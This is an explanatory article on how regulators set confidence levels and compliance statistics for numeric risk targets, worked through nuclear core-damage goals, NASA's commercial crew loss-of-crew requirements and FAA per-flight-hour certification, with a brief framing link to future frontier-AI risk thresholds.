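# How safety regulators specify confidence levels for meeting numeric risk targets

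## What a numeric risk target leaves unspecified

A numeric risk target is a number that an estimated probability, frequency or expected harm should not exceed. Regulators and standards bodies set such targets for airliners, crewed spacecraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, dams and offshore platforms. Some are legal limits, some are contract requirements, and some are guidelines that inspectors consider. Most concern accidents too rare to check by counting, so engineers compare the target with an estimate, which can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A target therefore needs a rule for how to treat that error, and regulators in different industries have written very different rules. A numeric threshold for catastrophic risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) will need one too.

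Nuclear regulators, for example, use numeric targets for the frequency of core damage, an accident that overheats a reactor's fuel so badly that the radioactive material, if it escaped, could harm the public. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises the numbers used around the world. A common benchmark is one in 100,000 per reactor-year, or 10 in a million. Suppose two analysts study the same reactor with the same model and data. One reports that the frequency is as likely to be below 3 in a million as above it, and concludes that the reactor meets the target. The other reports 95% confidence only that the frequency is below 30 in a million, and concludes that the reactor misses the target. Neither has made a mistake, because the target doesn't specify how confident an analyst must be that the frequency is below 10 in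 a million.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A frequency is the average number of events per unit of time. A frequency of ten in a million per year means one event every 100,000 years on average, which is easy to misread. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a primer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls such an interval a theoretical concept. An analyst can still use the frequency to calculate the chance of an accident in any given period, or the frequency of several things going wrong together.

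A frequency already describes aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation in what happens, such as which flight suffers a failure or which year brings the accident. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the true probability or the right model. Siu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pump. The number of times it fails in a run of trials varies by chance, so uncertainty about that number is aleatory. Uncertainty about the pump's underlying failure rate is epistemic, and some of it remains after the trials because another run would give a different count. They add that the line between the two is a modelling decision, so analysts have to state what their model treats as random.

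For a complex plant, the estimate usually comes from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident scenarios and combines their probabilities and consequences. The chemical industry calls this quantitative risk assessment. According to NRC guidance, the model captures aleatory uncertainty, the randomness of the events in it, while epistemic uncertainty concerns how analysts formulate the model. The NRC lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter uncertainty (the input values may be off), model uncertainty (the equations or logic may be wrong) and completeness uncertainty (whole scenarios may be missing). Because a model with missing scenarios is also wrong, the term "model uncertainty" can cover both faulty structure and gaps.

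The two analysts at the reactor both accept that core damage would occur at random, but they disagree about how to handle uncertainty in its frequency. A target stated only as a frequency does not specify how to do this.

### Ways to sum up an uncertain frequency

An analyst who does not know the true frequency can assign a probability distribution to its possible values. A percentile of that distribution is the value below which the analyst believes the true frequency lies, with a stated probability. The median is the 50th percentile, and the mean is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability.

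For rare accidents, the mean is usually higher than the median, because a frequency cannot be below zero but can be many times higher than the central estimate. Suppose ten models of a plant are equally credible, and nine give a frequency of 1 in a million while the tenth gives 100 in a million. The median is 1 in a million, but the mean is 10.9 in a million, of which the tenth model contributes 10.

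The compliance statistic is the summary value that the regulator compares with the target. Engineers often say they use a "best estimate", a central estimate made without deliberate bias. Some regimes use this term for the mean, others for the median, and others for the single most likely value.

Percentiles of belief are often confused with upper confidence bounds. An upper confidence bound is calculated from data by a method whose results would lie above the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 70% or 90%. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary* of reliability statistics explains that this share is a property of the procedure, and that any one interval either contains the true value or does not. A percentile of belief, however, applies directly to the plant in question, and an analyst can produce one from judgement, without failure data.

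The 95th percentile of a belief distribution and a 95% upper confidence bound can differ even when both come from the same record. US power reactors had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years. George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner from 2010 to 2014, shows the distribution of belief that follows from this count alone. Its mean is 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year and its 95th percentile is 7.8 in 10,000. The chi-square method used in functional safety would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 12 in 10,000 from this record. At that rate, a record of one accident or none would occur only 5% of the time. The two figures differ because the percentile depends on what the analyst believed before seeing the data, which the confidence bound does not use. A different starting belief would have made them equal. A rule that requires "95% confidence" without specifying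 the method therefore allows either figure.

### One estimate, three summaries

In this example, the yearly frequency of a serious accident at a facility is uncertain, with a median of 3 in a million and a 95th percentile of 30 in a million. The distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. Analysts often use this shape for quantities they know only to within a multiplicative factor.

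On a bell curve the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Call the standard deviation of the logarithm σ (sigma). Ten times the median is then 1.645σ above it on the logarithmic scale, so

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). Here σ²/2 is 0.98 and exp(0.98) is about 2.7, so

mean = 3 in a million × 2.7 ≈ 8 in a million.

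On the logarithmic scale the mean lies σ/2, or 0.70, standard deviations above the median, which puts it near the 76th percentile. With a target of 10 in a million per year, the results are these:

| Compliance statistic | Value (per million years) | Against a target of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | passes |
| Mean | 8 | passes |
| 95th percentile | 30 | fails |

The analyst's own distribution leaves about one chance in five that the true frequency is above the target.

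A spread this wide is not unusual. Siu and colleagues explain core damage frequency using a distribution of the same shape, with a median of 10 in a million and a mean of 27 in a million, where the mean again falls at the 76th percentile.

The verdicts depend on the distribution's spread as well as its median. If the median stays at 3 in a million and better evidence shrinks the 95th percentile to three times the median, the mean falls to 3.7 in a million and the 95th percentile to 9, and the facility passes on all counts. If the 95th percentile is instead thirty times the same median, the mean rises to about 25 in a million and the facility also fails on the mean. A test on the median therefore makes no allowance for epistemic uncertainty, while a test on the mean makes some, but the amount is a by-product of the distribution's shape. The mean is not always a more lenient test than the 95th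 percentile, because the mean of a lognormal distribution is the higher of the two once the 95th percentile exceeds roughly 220 times the median.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean risk estimates with its safety goals. According to Siu and colleagues, NRC staff had discussed using two tests, such as the mean together with the 90th percentile, but settled on the mean alone. One critic inside the agency, Abramson, argued in *Some drawbacks in using the mean probability* (1990) that a high percentile such as the 85th can be preferable.

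### What a complete criterion has to fix

For two honest analysts to apply a numeric risk criterion in the same way, it has to specify seven things: the harmful event, the unit of exposure, what the figure averages over, the compliance statistic, the confidence level, the treatment of model uncertainty, and what happens if the target is missed. Nuclear criteria are among the most developed anywhere, but even those with similar numbers differ on nearly all of these.

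A numeric risk target does not by itself specify which event it limits or which causes count. Several countries set a target for a "large release" of radioactive material, but they define the term differently. Gordon and colleagues report that Finland and Japan count a release of 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, Swedish operators count anything over 0.1% of the core's inventory, and Hungary defines the term in words, without a quantity. For new French plants, the figure is 10 in a million per reactor-year when analysts include every type of failure and hazard except malicious acts, but 1 in a million when they include only accidents that begin inside the plant and leave out hazards.

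Exposure is the time, or the number of flights or operations, over which the event could happen. A site with six reactors, each at 10 in a million per reactor-year, has a core damage frequency of about 60 in a million per site-year. British regulators calculate the risk of death to people nearby for the whole site, while South Korean regulators calculate it for each reactor, so people living near a British site and a Korean site can face quite different total risks even when the two figures are the same.

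A risk criterion can average over time, people or machines, and an average can hide peaks. Dutch regulators limit core damage frequency to 1 in a million per reactor-year and require that it never exceed 100 in a million at any instant. Without the second limit, a plant could meet the yearly limit despite a short period of much higher risk, such as an afternoon when half the backup equipment is out for maintenance. As for people, the NRC's safety goals concern the average individual in the vicinity of a plant, whereas chemical risk analysts often calculate the risk to an imaginary person who stays at one spot 24 hours a day.

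Averaging over machines is the most misleading of these. Apostolakis rejects an estimate based on one accident in 3,839 reactor-years. The resulting rate of 2.6 in 10,000 reactor-years would put American reactors above the US objective of 1 in 10,000, but the calculation assumes that all the reactors, including Three Mile Island, are interchangeable, and owners and regulators changed a great deal after that accident. He gives the example of US presidents, where four assassinations in 211 years give a rate of 0.019 a year, which nobody should take for the risk to a modern president. The objection is fair, but an analyst who refuses to pool the record has to rely more heavily on a model.

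Some evidence casts doubt on how far risk models can be relied on. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from across Europe, including consultancies, research institutes and the major hazards unit of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, each analysed the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the estimates ranged from 2 in 100 million per year to 4 in 10,000 per year, a factor of 20,000. They differed because teams assumed different lengths of pipe, some ignored that a pipe was in use only part of the time, and some took different failure rates from the same database.

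Much of this disagreement cancelled out in the totals, but what remained could still change a planning decision. Planners often draw a line around a hazardous plant at the distance where a person permanently present would face a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. Five teams produced estimates of that distance that could be compared, and they ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. If each line is treated as a circle, a house 1,200 metres from the plant would be inside the line for two teams and outside it for three. The teams that estimated probabilities agreed almost completely on which accidents were the most and least likely, so their rankings deserve more trust than their absolute numbers, but a numeric target requires the absolute numbers.

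Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of systems, in which each team's stated error range was significantly narrower than the spread between teams. A compliance statistic such as a 95th percentile, when calculated inside one model, reflects only the uncertainty that its analysts thought to include, and the true value may lie well outside that range. A criterion therefore has to state how analysts must handle the remaining uncertainty, whether by running rival models, submitting to outside review, adding a margin, or using a method that the regulator has chosen for everyone.

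Finally, a numeric target does not specify what happens when a facility misses it. Swiss law sets both a limit of 100 in a million per reactor-year for core damage at existing plants and an objective of 10 in a million. British nuclear regulators publish pairs of figures. New facilities should meet at least the laxer one, and inspectors will generally not press for improvements beyond the stricter one. Gordon and colleagues found no numeric criteria set by the regulator in Belgium, Germany, Spain or Sweden. Comparing two countries' numbers is almost no use without comparing the consequences of missing them, because a demanding statistic with a mild consequence can constrain an operator less than a lenient statistic backed by the power to close the plant.

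A fully specified version of the opening target might require that the 95th percentile of core damage frequency per reactor-year, averaged over a year of operation and counting fires, floods and earthquakes, not exceed 10 in a million. The operator would have to calculate it with an independently reviewed model and repeat the calculation under the main rival assumptions. A reactor that missed the target would have to shut down until the operator had fixed the cause. The two analysts would then at least agree on what the rule requires.

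### Where the allowance for uncertainty can go

Few regimes specify everything a numeric target leaves open, and most concentrate their caution in one place. The most visible place is the compliance statistic, the value that is compared with the target. If a regulator chooses the mean or a high percentile of the estimated risk, the safety margin grows with the analyst's uncertainty, and the rest of the analysis can aim for realism. NASA's requirements on the loss of a crew and aviation authorities' use of an average probability per flight hour both rely largely on this choice.

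Analysts can also build in caution earlier by using conservative inputs, which are assumptions chosen to overstate risk, instead of stating a confidence level. British industrial regulators rely heavily on such cautious estimates. The method takes little work and needs no probability distributions, but the caution compounds in ways that are hard to see. If an analyst multiplies three independent and equally uncertain lognormal inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, the result is at about the 99.8th percentile of the product, a level nobody chose.

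Dutch rules on risk to people living near hazardous sites prescribe the calculation, which makes the government, rather than the analyst, responsible for the method. Requiring everyone to use the same method and failure rates would remove most of the spread among the seven ammonia teams' results, but if the method were wrong, all seven results would be wrong.

A regulator can instead specify the confidence level. Standards for functional safety, the engineering of automatic protective systems, do this for failure data, and a few laws set a percentage. In the lognormal example, the target is near the 80th percentile, so requiring a much higher percentile would turn a pass into a fail. This approach is the easiest to audit, as long as the rule also specifies whether the percentage refers to a confidence bound or to a share of belief.

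Finally, a regulator can accept a central estimate of the risk and require a separate judgement of how far to trust it. Dam safety regulation works this way, and offshore petroleum regulation has moved towards it.

Caution can be added in more than one of these places, which creates a hazard. An analyst may pad the inputs and hand the result to an official who, unaware of the padding, applies a strict percentile and then a further margin. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards warned about this in 1991, in a passage that Siu and colleagues quote. The committee advised analysts to be realistic and officials to add the caution when they use the results. If both are conservative, it wrote, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered."

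## Crewed spaceflight: NASA's loss-of-crew requirements

After retiring the Space Shuttle in 2011, NASA turned to two private companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station: SpaceX, which developed the Crew Dragon capsule, and Boeing, which developed Starliner. NASA set a loss-of-crew requirement for both capsules, which is a maximum probability that an accident during a mission kills or seriously injures a crew member. SpaceNews reported in late 2017 that the limit was 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission, including launch and re-entry. NASA's figure for the Shuttle at the end of its life was 1 in 90, on much shorter flights.

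Ascent and entry have their own limits. Ed Mango, who then managed the commercial crew programme, told Boing Boing (2011) that NASA wanted 1 in 500 for ascent and, independently, 1 in 500 for entry, so that a company could not offset a riskier entry with a very safe ascent. Together those risks add up to 1 in 250, which exceeds the overall limit of 1 in 270 even before counting any risk in orbit. NASA's formal requirements of 2017 set 1 in 500 for the two phases combined, or 1 in 1,000 each if a company splits the allowance evenly. That leaves about 1 in 590 for the 210 days in orbit.

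### A mean with no confidence level

No company could show compliance by flying, because even a limit of 1 in 200 would require about 460 consecutive flights without a loss to reach 90% confidence. NASA therefore relies on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts break each accident scenario down into basic events, such as a valve sticking or a parachute failing to open, and give each event a range of possible probabilities. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that analysts then carry these ranges through the model's logic. A computer can do this by drawing one value for every basic event, calculating the total risk, and repeating the process thousands of times. The totals form the distribution for loss of crew.

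NASA compares the mean of that distribution with the limit. A 2011 memorandum to NASA's Administrator specified the mean for missions to the space station, and NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) includes it in the requirements for the companies. Verification succeeds when the calculated mean is no greater than the limit, and NASA specified no confidence level. The assessment runs from the moment the crew boards until they leave the capsule after landing. NASA's plans for rescuing a stranded crew were unfinished, so it told analysts to assume that a rescue would be between 97% and 99% effective, with every value in that range equally likely, and to multiply this by the chance of a successful re-entry.

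The same document does set confidence levels for other requirements. For example, an analysis of moving the capsule between docking ports must show, with 90% confidence, that at least 99.73% of cases succeed. Engineers can simulate the manoeuvre as often as they like, and 852 runs without a failure would be enough. That confidence level accounts for the limited number of runs but assumes the simulator is right. A PRA's uncertainty comes mostly from its inputs and structure, and more computer runs cannot reduce that uncertainty.

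A good argument for using the mean is that, unlike the median or the 95th percentile, it is the probability an analyst ought to assign to losing the crew on a single mission. Suppose a vehicle's true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing the crew on the next flight is then the average of the two, about 1 in 182.

Only the mean counts towards the commercial crew requirement, and a mean does not show how wide the distribution is. Kennedy (2018), in *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight*, warns that loss-of-crew values are often means of a very wide range and should not be treated as exact. Older NASA procedures (2004) required analysts to quantify the uncertainty and called for medians and upper and lower bounds alongside the mean, so managers were supposed to see the spread.

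NASA also has safety rules that do not depend on the loss-of-crew estimate. Companies must generally design the vehicle so that one failure, and sometimes two, cannot cause a catastrophe. They may count a launch escape system toward the estimate but not toward this requirement, so they cannot justify omitting a backup with an optimistic estimate of how well the escape system works.

### Orbital debris and the final figure

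The hardest part of the requirement concerned micrometeoroids and orbital debris, the small natural particles and spacecraft fragments that strike anything in orbit. A capsule docked at the station is exposed to them for 210 days, and a small hole in its heat shield could kill the crew on the way home. In 2011, Mango had named debris as the main reason the overall figure was 1 in 270.

In March 2015 NASA changed the companies' loss-of-crew value to measure how robust the design itself was against debris. The 2017 document sets the limit at a mean of 1 in 200 for the whole mission, and the calculation must exclude protective measures run by the station, such as heat shield inspections. NASA officials still cited 1 in 270 in public. The two figures are compatible if inspections and similar measures remove about a quarter of the risk, which is probably what NASA intended. An observer who compares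 a company's result with the wrong figure could easily misjudge whether it meets the requirement.

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought that neither SpaceX nor Boeing was likely to meet the requirement, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*. At its October 2017 meeting, the panel named debris protection as the biggest challenge. It also said that the focus on worst cases had improved both designs.

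Lisa Colloredo, the programme's deputy manager, was more hopeful a month later. She told a NASA advisory committee that both companies would probably meet the figure or come close, and that NASA would either confirm compliance or accept a variance, a formal exception in a specific area. The companies had strengthened their heat shields and added parachute tests. NASA was also mounting experiments on the station and on cargo capsules to improve its model of the debris.

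NASA reported a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 276 for Crew Dragon when the capsule first carried astronauts in May 2020. That is about 2% below the limit of 1 in 270, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A modest revision of the debris model alone could have pushed the estimate over the limit. Still, the companies had brought the calculated risk down to roughly the level NASA wanted, and the redesigns along the way were real improvements.

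### Safety thresholds and safety goals

New spacecraft usually become safer as engineers find and fix their faults, so NASA sets two levels of acceptable risk. The safety threshold is the highest risk NASA will tolerate when a system starts flying, and NASA uses it in deciding whether to acquire the system. The safety goal is a stricter level for repeated missions over the long term. NASA requires a programme to keep running safety upgrades until it meets its goal, although Dezfuli and colleagues note that NASA's rules do not specify how quickly safety must improve.

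Under NASA's safety handbook, a system that meets these numbers should also be "as safe as reasonably practicable". This means that, however low the calculated risk already is, its designers should keep making it safer until further gains would require disproportionate sacrifices of money, time or performance.

The threshold and the goal are limits on the actual risk, including the risk from accidents nobody has thought of, but a PRA includes only the accidents its analysts modeled. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore argue that it is a mistake to compare a PRA's mean directly with the threshold, particularly for a new vehicle.

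### A margin for what the model leaves out

Two Shuttle crews died because of hazards that engineers knew about but underrated. In 1986, rubber seals in a booster let hot gas escape, which destroyed Challenger. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank punctured Columbia's wing during launch, and the vehicle broke up on re-entry. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett try to measure how much risk of this kind a typical assessment misses.

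Estimates of the Shuttle's risk had varied widely. In 1982 the consultancy J. H. Wiggins relied on engineering judgement and put the chance of losing a crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another analyst made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. In 2011 Teri Hamlin and colleagues used the most detailed Shuttle model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to reassess the vehicle as it had stood before each launch. They put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12.

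Benjamin and colleagues then removed from that model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to estimate what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. The reassessed risk was about five times that estimate before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th. Although the reassessed risk fell overall between those flights, it rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris hit the vehicle.

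Rockets showed a similar pattern. Across 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the earliest launches failed, compared with about 7% over the long run. For the vehicles examined in detail, the probability of a loss typically halved over about 40 flights as engineers fixed each newly exposed fault. In nuclear power, three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years gave a rate four times higher than the first full probabilistic risk assessment of reactors had predicted.

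They use this record to suggest a margin ratio, which is the risk missing from the PRA divided by the calculated risk. A ratio of 4 means the total risk is five times the calculated risk. They consider 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. The last column of the table below applies each ratio to a limit of 1 in 270.

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main evidence | Calculated risk needed to meet 1 in 270 |
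|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, with risk levelled off | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights | 1 in 270 |
| About 1 | New, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety before cost | Delta rocket, first 75 flights | 1 in 540 |
| About 2 | New, moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights | 1 in 810 |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,350 |
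| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, first 75 flights | 1 in 2,700 |

A new vehicle with a calculated risk of 1 in 276 would pass if no margin were added. Its estimated total risk would be 1 in 138 with a ratio of 1, and 1 in 55 with a ratio of 4. The choice of table row therefore affects the estimate far more than the choice between the mean and the median is likely to.

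The evidence for the exact ratios is limited. Most rows are based on a single vehicle, and most of the rocket programmes never had a PRA, so the calculated risk they might have reported had to be reconstructed. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods give significantly different early failure rates for the same rockets, and they offer the ratios as an indication of size, not as a rule. The record is good evidence that new systems need a large margin, but it gives little basis for choosing 2 rather than 4.

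Because the margin is a multiple of the calculated risk, a company that halves its calculated risk also halves its margin, even if the unknown risks have not changed. Benjamin and colleagues defend the multiple by arguing that many safety improvements protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, which also helped against damage from debris. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this reasoning fails when a fix addresses only one scenario.

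Dezfuli and colleagues propose that NASA subtract the margin from its threshold and give the company the stricter limit that results. The company would have to show that its calculated risk meets this limit, while NASA would have to justify the size of the margin. This division seems sensible, since a company has little reason to look for evidence that its own assessment is incomplete. As flights reveal new hazards, analysts would add them to the model and the margin would shrink.

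NASA's policies traditionally required reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but no margin on the probability of losing a crew. In its report for 2014, the safety panel objected to this for the Space Launch System and Orion, the rocket and capsule for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon. It warned that the actual risk, especially on early flights, "could be significantly higher" than the PRA result, and called for "a healthy margin" between that result and the threshold.

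### Would Falcon 9 reach 1 in 1,000?

A rocket can fail from causes that its PRA omits, and another way to account for them is to forecast risk from the flight record. In *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, Everett and Dezfuli (2016) used the record of the rocket that would launch Crew Dragon. They estimated the probability that the risk to the crew on ascent would fall to 1 in 1,000 within forty flights.

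They assumed that reliability follows a simple curve:

R = 1 − αT^(−β)

Here R is the chance that flight number T succeeds, α is the chance that the first flight fails, and β sets how quickly reliability improves. (They used a slightly different curve for negative β, which means that the rocket is becoming less reliable.) Before considering Falcon 9's record, they treated every value of α from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They allowed β to range from −0.5 to 1 and treated 0.45 as the most likely value, because the Shuttle and two other rockets had values between 0.41 and 0.50. They then used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities with new evidence, to take account of Falcon 9's 18 successes followed by one failure.

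The mean forecast of Falcon 9's reliability was 93.8% for its next flight and 95% for its fortieth. The capsule can escape a failing rocket, so the risk of losing the crew on ascent is the chance that the rocket fails multiplied by the chance that the escape fails. If escape works 85% of the time, a risk of 1 in 1,000 requires a rocket that is 99.3% reliable. Everett and Dezfuli found a 6% chance that Falcon 9 would be that reliable by its fortieth flight. Even with an unbroken run of successes, the mean forecast would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

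The forecast depends heavily on its starting assumptions. Taken alone, a record that ends in a failure suggests that the rocket is getting slightly worse, and the prediction of improvement came from experience with other vehicles. Everett and Dezfuli varied their starting assumptions and reached the same overall conclusion, but they did not test other curve shapes.

Falcon 9 then did far better than the study's central forecast, matching what the study had treated as an unlikely best case. One rocket exploded on the ground in September 2016, before a test firing, but the next in-flight failure did not come until July 2024, after more than 300 consecutive successes. The forecast may still have been reasonable, since 19 flights could not have justified much confidence in 99.3%. But the outcome shows how wide the uncertainty was, and that a forecast based on other rockets can be too pessimistic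 about an unusually good one.

Everett and Dezfuli said they were not predicting whether SpaceX would meet NASA's requirement. A company meets it by calculating a low enough figure with a PRA, and they regarded such a figure as "scant evidence" of the actual risk. A vehicle could therefore meet the requirement even if specialists who had studied its flight record thought it very unlikely to be as safe as calculated. Dezfuli worked at NASA, but the paper carries a disclaimer that it does not state the agency's position.

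### Comparing designs or stating how safe they are

According to The Space Review's *Recalculating risk*, William Gerstenmaier, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, told a conference in February 2017 that the loss-of-crew figure is good for comparing designs but not for stating how safe a vehicle is in absolute terms. Errors that two designs share, such as a faulty debris model, matter less in a comparison. The ammonia store teams likewise agreed more closely on rankings than on absolute numbers.

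Gerstenmaier added that designers can improve the figure without making the vehicle safer. Adding a backup system gives "a nice bump" in the estimate, but it also makes the vehicle more complex and may create interactions that nobody has modelled. If the margin is set as a multiple of the calculated risk, adding the backup would shrink the margin even though the unknown risks might be growing.

He also argued that a vehicle rated at 1 in 75 might be safer than one rated at 1 in 100 if the 1 in 100 figure is more uncertain. This argument works when the extra uncertainty comes from accidents missing from the model, because the calculated mean omits them. But if both figures are true means, they already include the uncertainty, and the crew should prefer the 1 in 100 vehicle for its next flight.

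NASA eventually has to decide whether to put people on board, and using the figure only to compare designs cannot settle that, because the better of two designs may still be too dangerous. Gerstenmaier conceded that he had no better method for measuring absolute safety, and NASA kept the requirement. Colloredo defended it, saying that it had made the companies look at the largest contributors to risk and change their designs. The requirement can have that benefit even if the final number is inaccurate, but NASA would need an accurate number to justify flying a vehicle because it scored 1 in 276.

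## Aviation certification: average probability per flight hour

Airliner certification applies its risk targets to individual failure conditions, whereas NASA's loss-of-crew limit covers a whole mission. A failure condition is a dangerous or troublesome state that results from one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power or an engine reversing its thrust in flight. A manufacturer has to identify the failure conditions of its aircraft's systems, judge how bad each would be, and show that the worst are rare enough. The target for a catastrophic failure condition is a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour.

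The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to do this in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), though manufacturers may propose other methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching guidance, AMC 25.1309, which it publishes alongside neighbouring rules in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

### Severity classes

The worse the effect of a failure condition, the rarer it has to be:

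| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
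| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The verbal terms have their own definitions. For example, an "extremely improbable" condition is one that is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type.

Moving a failure condition up one class from major makes its target 100 times stricter, and the classification is a matter of judgement. When the FAA revised its rules, Canada's regulator argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined to adopt this definition, as it explains in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the published text of the new rule. It also dropped a draft note that would have defined a "small number" of fatal injuries as one. Manufacturers have long interpreted "small number" differently depending on the size of the aircraft, and the FAA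 will continue to accept this.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together.

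To check that total, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every system numerically and add up the results, which the regulators came to regard as onerous and somewhat impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1 in a million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion.

EASA admits that the hundred was chosen "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it ever since.

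The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so it doesn't cap the total risk. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the original total risk and still meet the target for each condition. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours over its life, a condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring, but a hundred such conditions would cause ten accidents on average.

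The FAA states that its probability figures are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because aircraft have proved acceptably safe in service. This safety record is good evidence for the certification method as a whole but weaker evidence for the figures, because the probability calculation is only one part of the method.

### Averaging over flights

The FAA defines average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of times a failure condition will occur over the operating lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Analysts calculate it in four steps.

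Suppose an aircraft has two actuators to move a control surface, a main one and a standby. Losing both would be catastrophic. The main actuator fails 4 times per million hours, and the crew notice at once. The standby fails once per million hours, but nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 500 hours. Engineers call this a latent failure.

The first step is to estimate the average flight length, here two hours. The second is to find the probability of the failure condition on a given flight. The main actuator has an 8 in a million chance of failing during any flight. The chance that the standby has already failed is close to zero just after a test and rises to about 500 in a million just before the next one.

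In the third step the analyst averages over all 250 flights between tests. The chance that the standby has failed averages 250 in a million, so the average probability of losing both actuators is

8 in a million × 250 in a million = 2 in a billion per flight.

Dividing by the length of the flight gives 1 in a billion per flight hour, so the design just meets the target. In general, the average probability per flight hour for a pair like this is λ₁ × λ₂ × T/2, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two failure rates and T is the time between tests.

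The failure rates in this calculation apply to mature components, after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. For failures that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA tells analysts to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. Dividing by the actual flight length would make the risk on a ten-hour flight look ten times smaller than on a one-hour flight, although both aircraft land once.

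The FAA averages over flights, some soon after a test and some just before one. This doesn't account for the analyst's uncertainty about the failure rates, whereas NASA averages over the values that the risk might have, given what its analysts don't know. An analyst who knew both failure rates perfectly would still have to average over flights, and one who was unsure of them would get a different average for every pair of rates that might be true.

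### No stated confidence level

The FAA sets no confidence level for the result and doesn't specify whether the failure rates should be means, medians or high percentiles. In paragraph 7.6.4 of the circular, it acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. It therefore loosens the targets by reading each one as "on the order of" a value. For a catastrophic condition, it may accept a result up to three times the nominal figure, and sometimes more. It also tells manufacturers to account for uncertainty "in a conservative way that does not compromise safety", which has the opposite effect.

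The actuators show how much this leaves open. Suppose the two failure rates above are medians, and that each has a 95th percentile three times higher. If the uncertainties are independent and lognormal, the same design produces four different figures:

| Figure the manufacturer reports | Per billion flight hours | Target of 1 | Target of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the result | 1.0 | meets | meets |
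| Mean of the result | 1.6 | misses | meets |
| 95th percentile of the result | 4.7 | misses | misses |
| Result with both failure rates at their 95th percentiles | 9.0 | misses | misses |

The median is hard to call conservative, and the FAA gives no rule for choosing among the other three.

A manufacturer can also make the design more conservative. If mechanics tested the standby every 100 hours instead of every 500, even the 95th percentile would fall just below 1 in a billion. The FAA allows manufacturers to lengthen such intervals later, once service data show the extra caution is unnecessary. Alternatively, a manufacturer can show that the conclusion would hold across the plausible range of data and assumptions.

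Some of the inputs that the FAA accepts without further justification differ widely. For example, its table of standard probabilities gives two figures for how often an aircraft gets into a condition that requires a stall warning: 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million flights, from a 2017 report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The second figure is 2,500 times lower, and the table doesn't include guidance on which to prefer.

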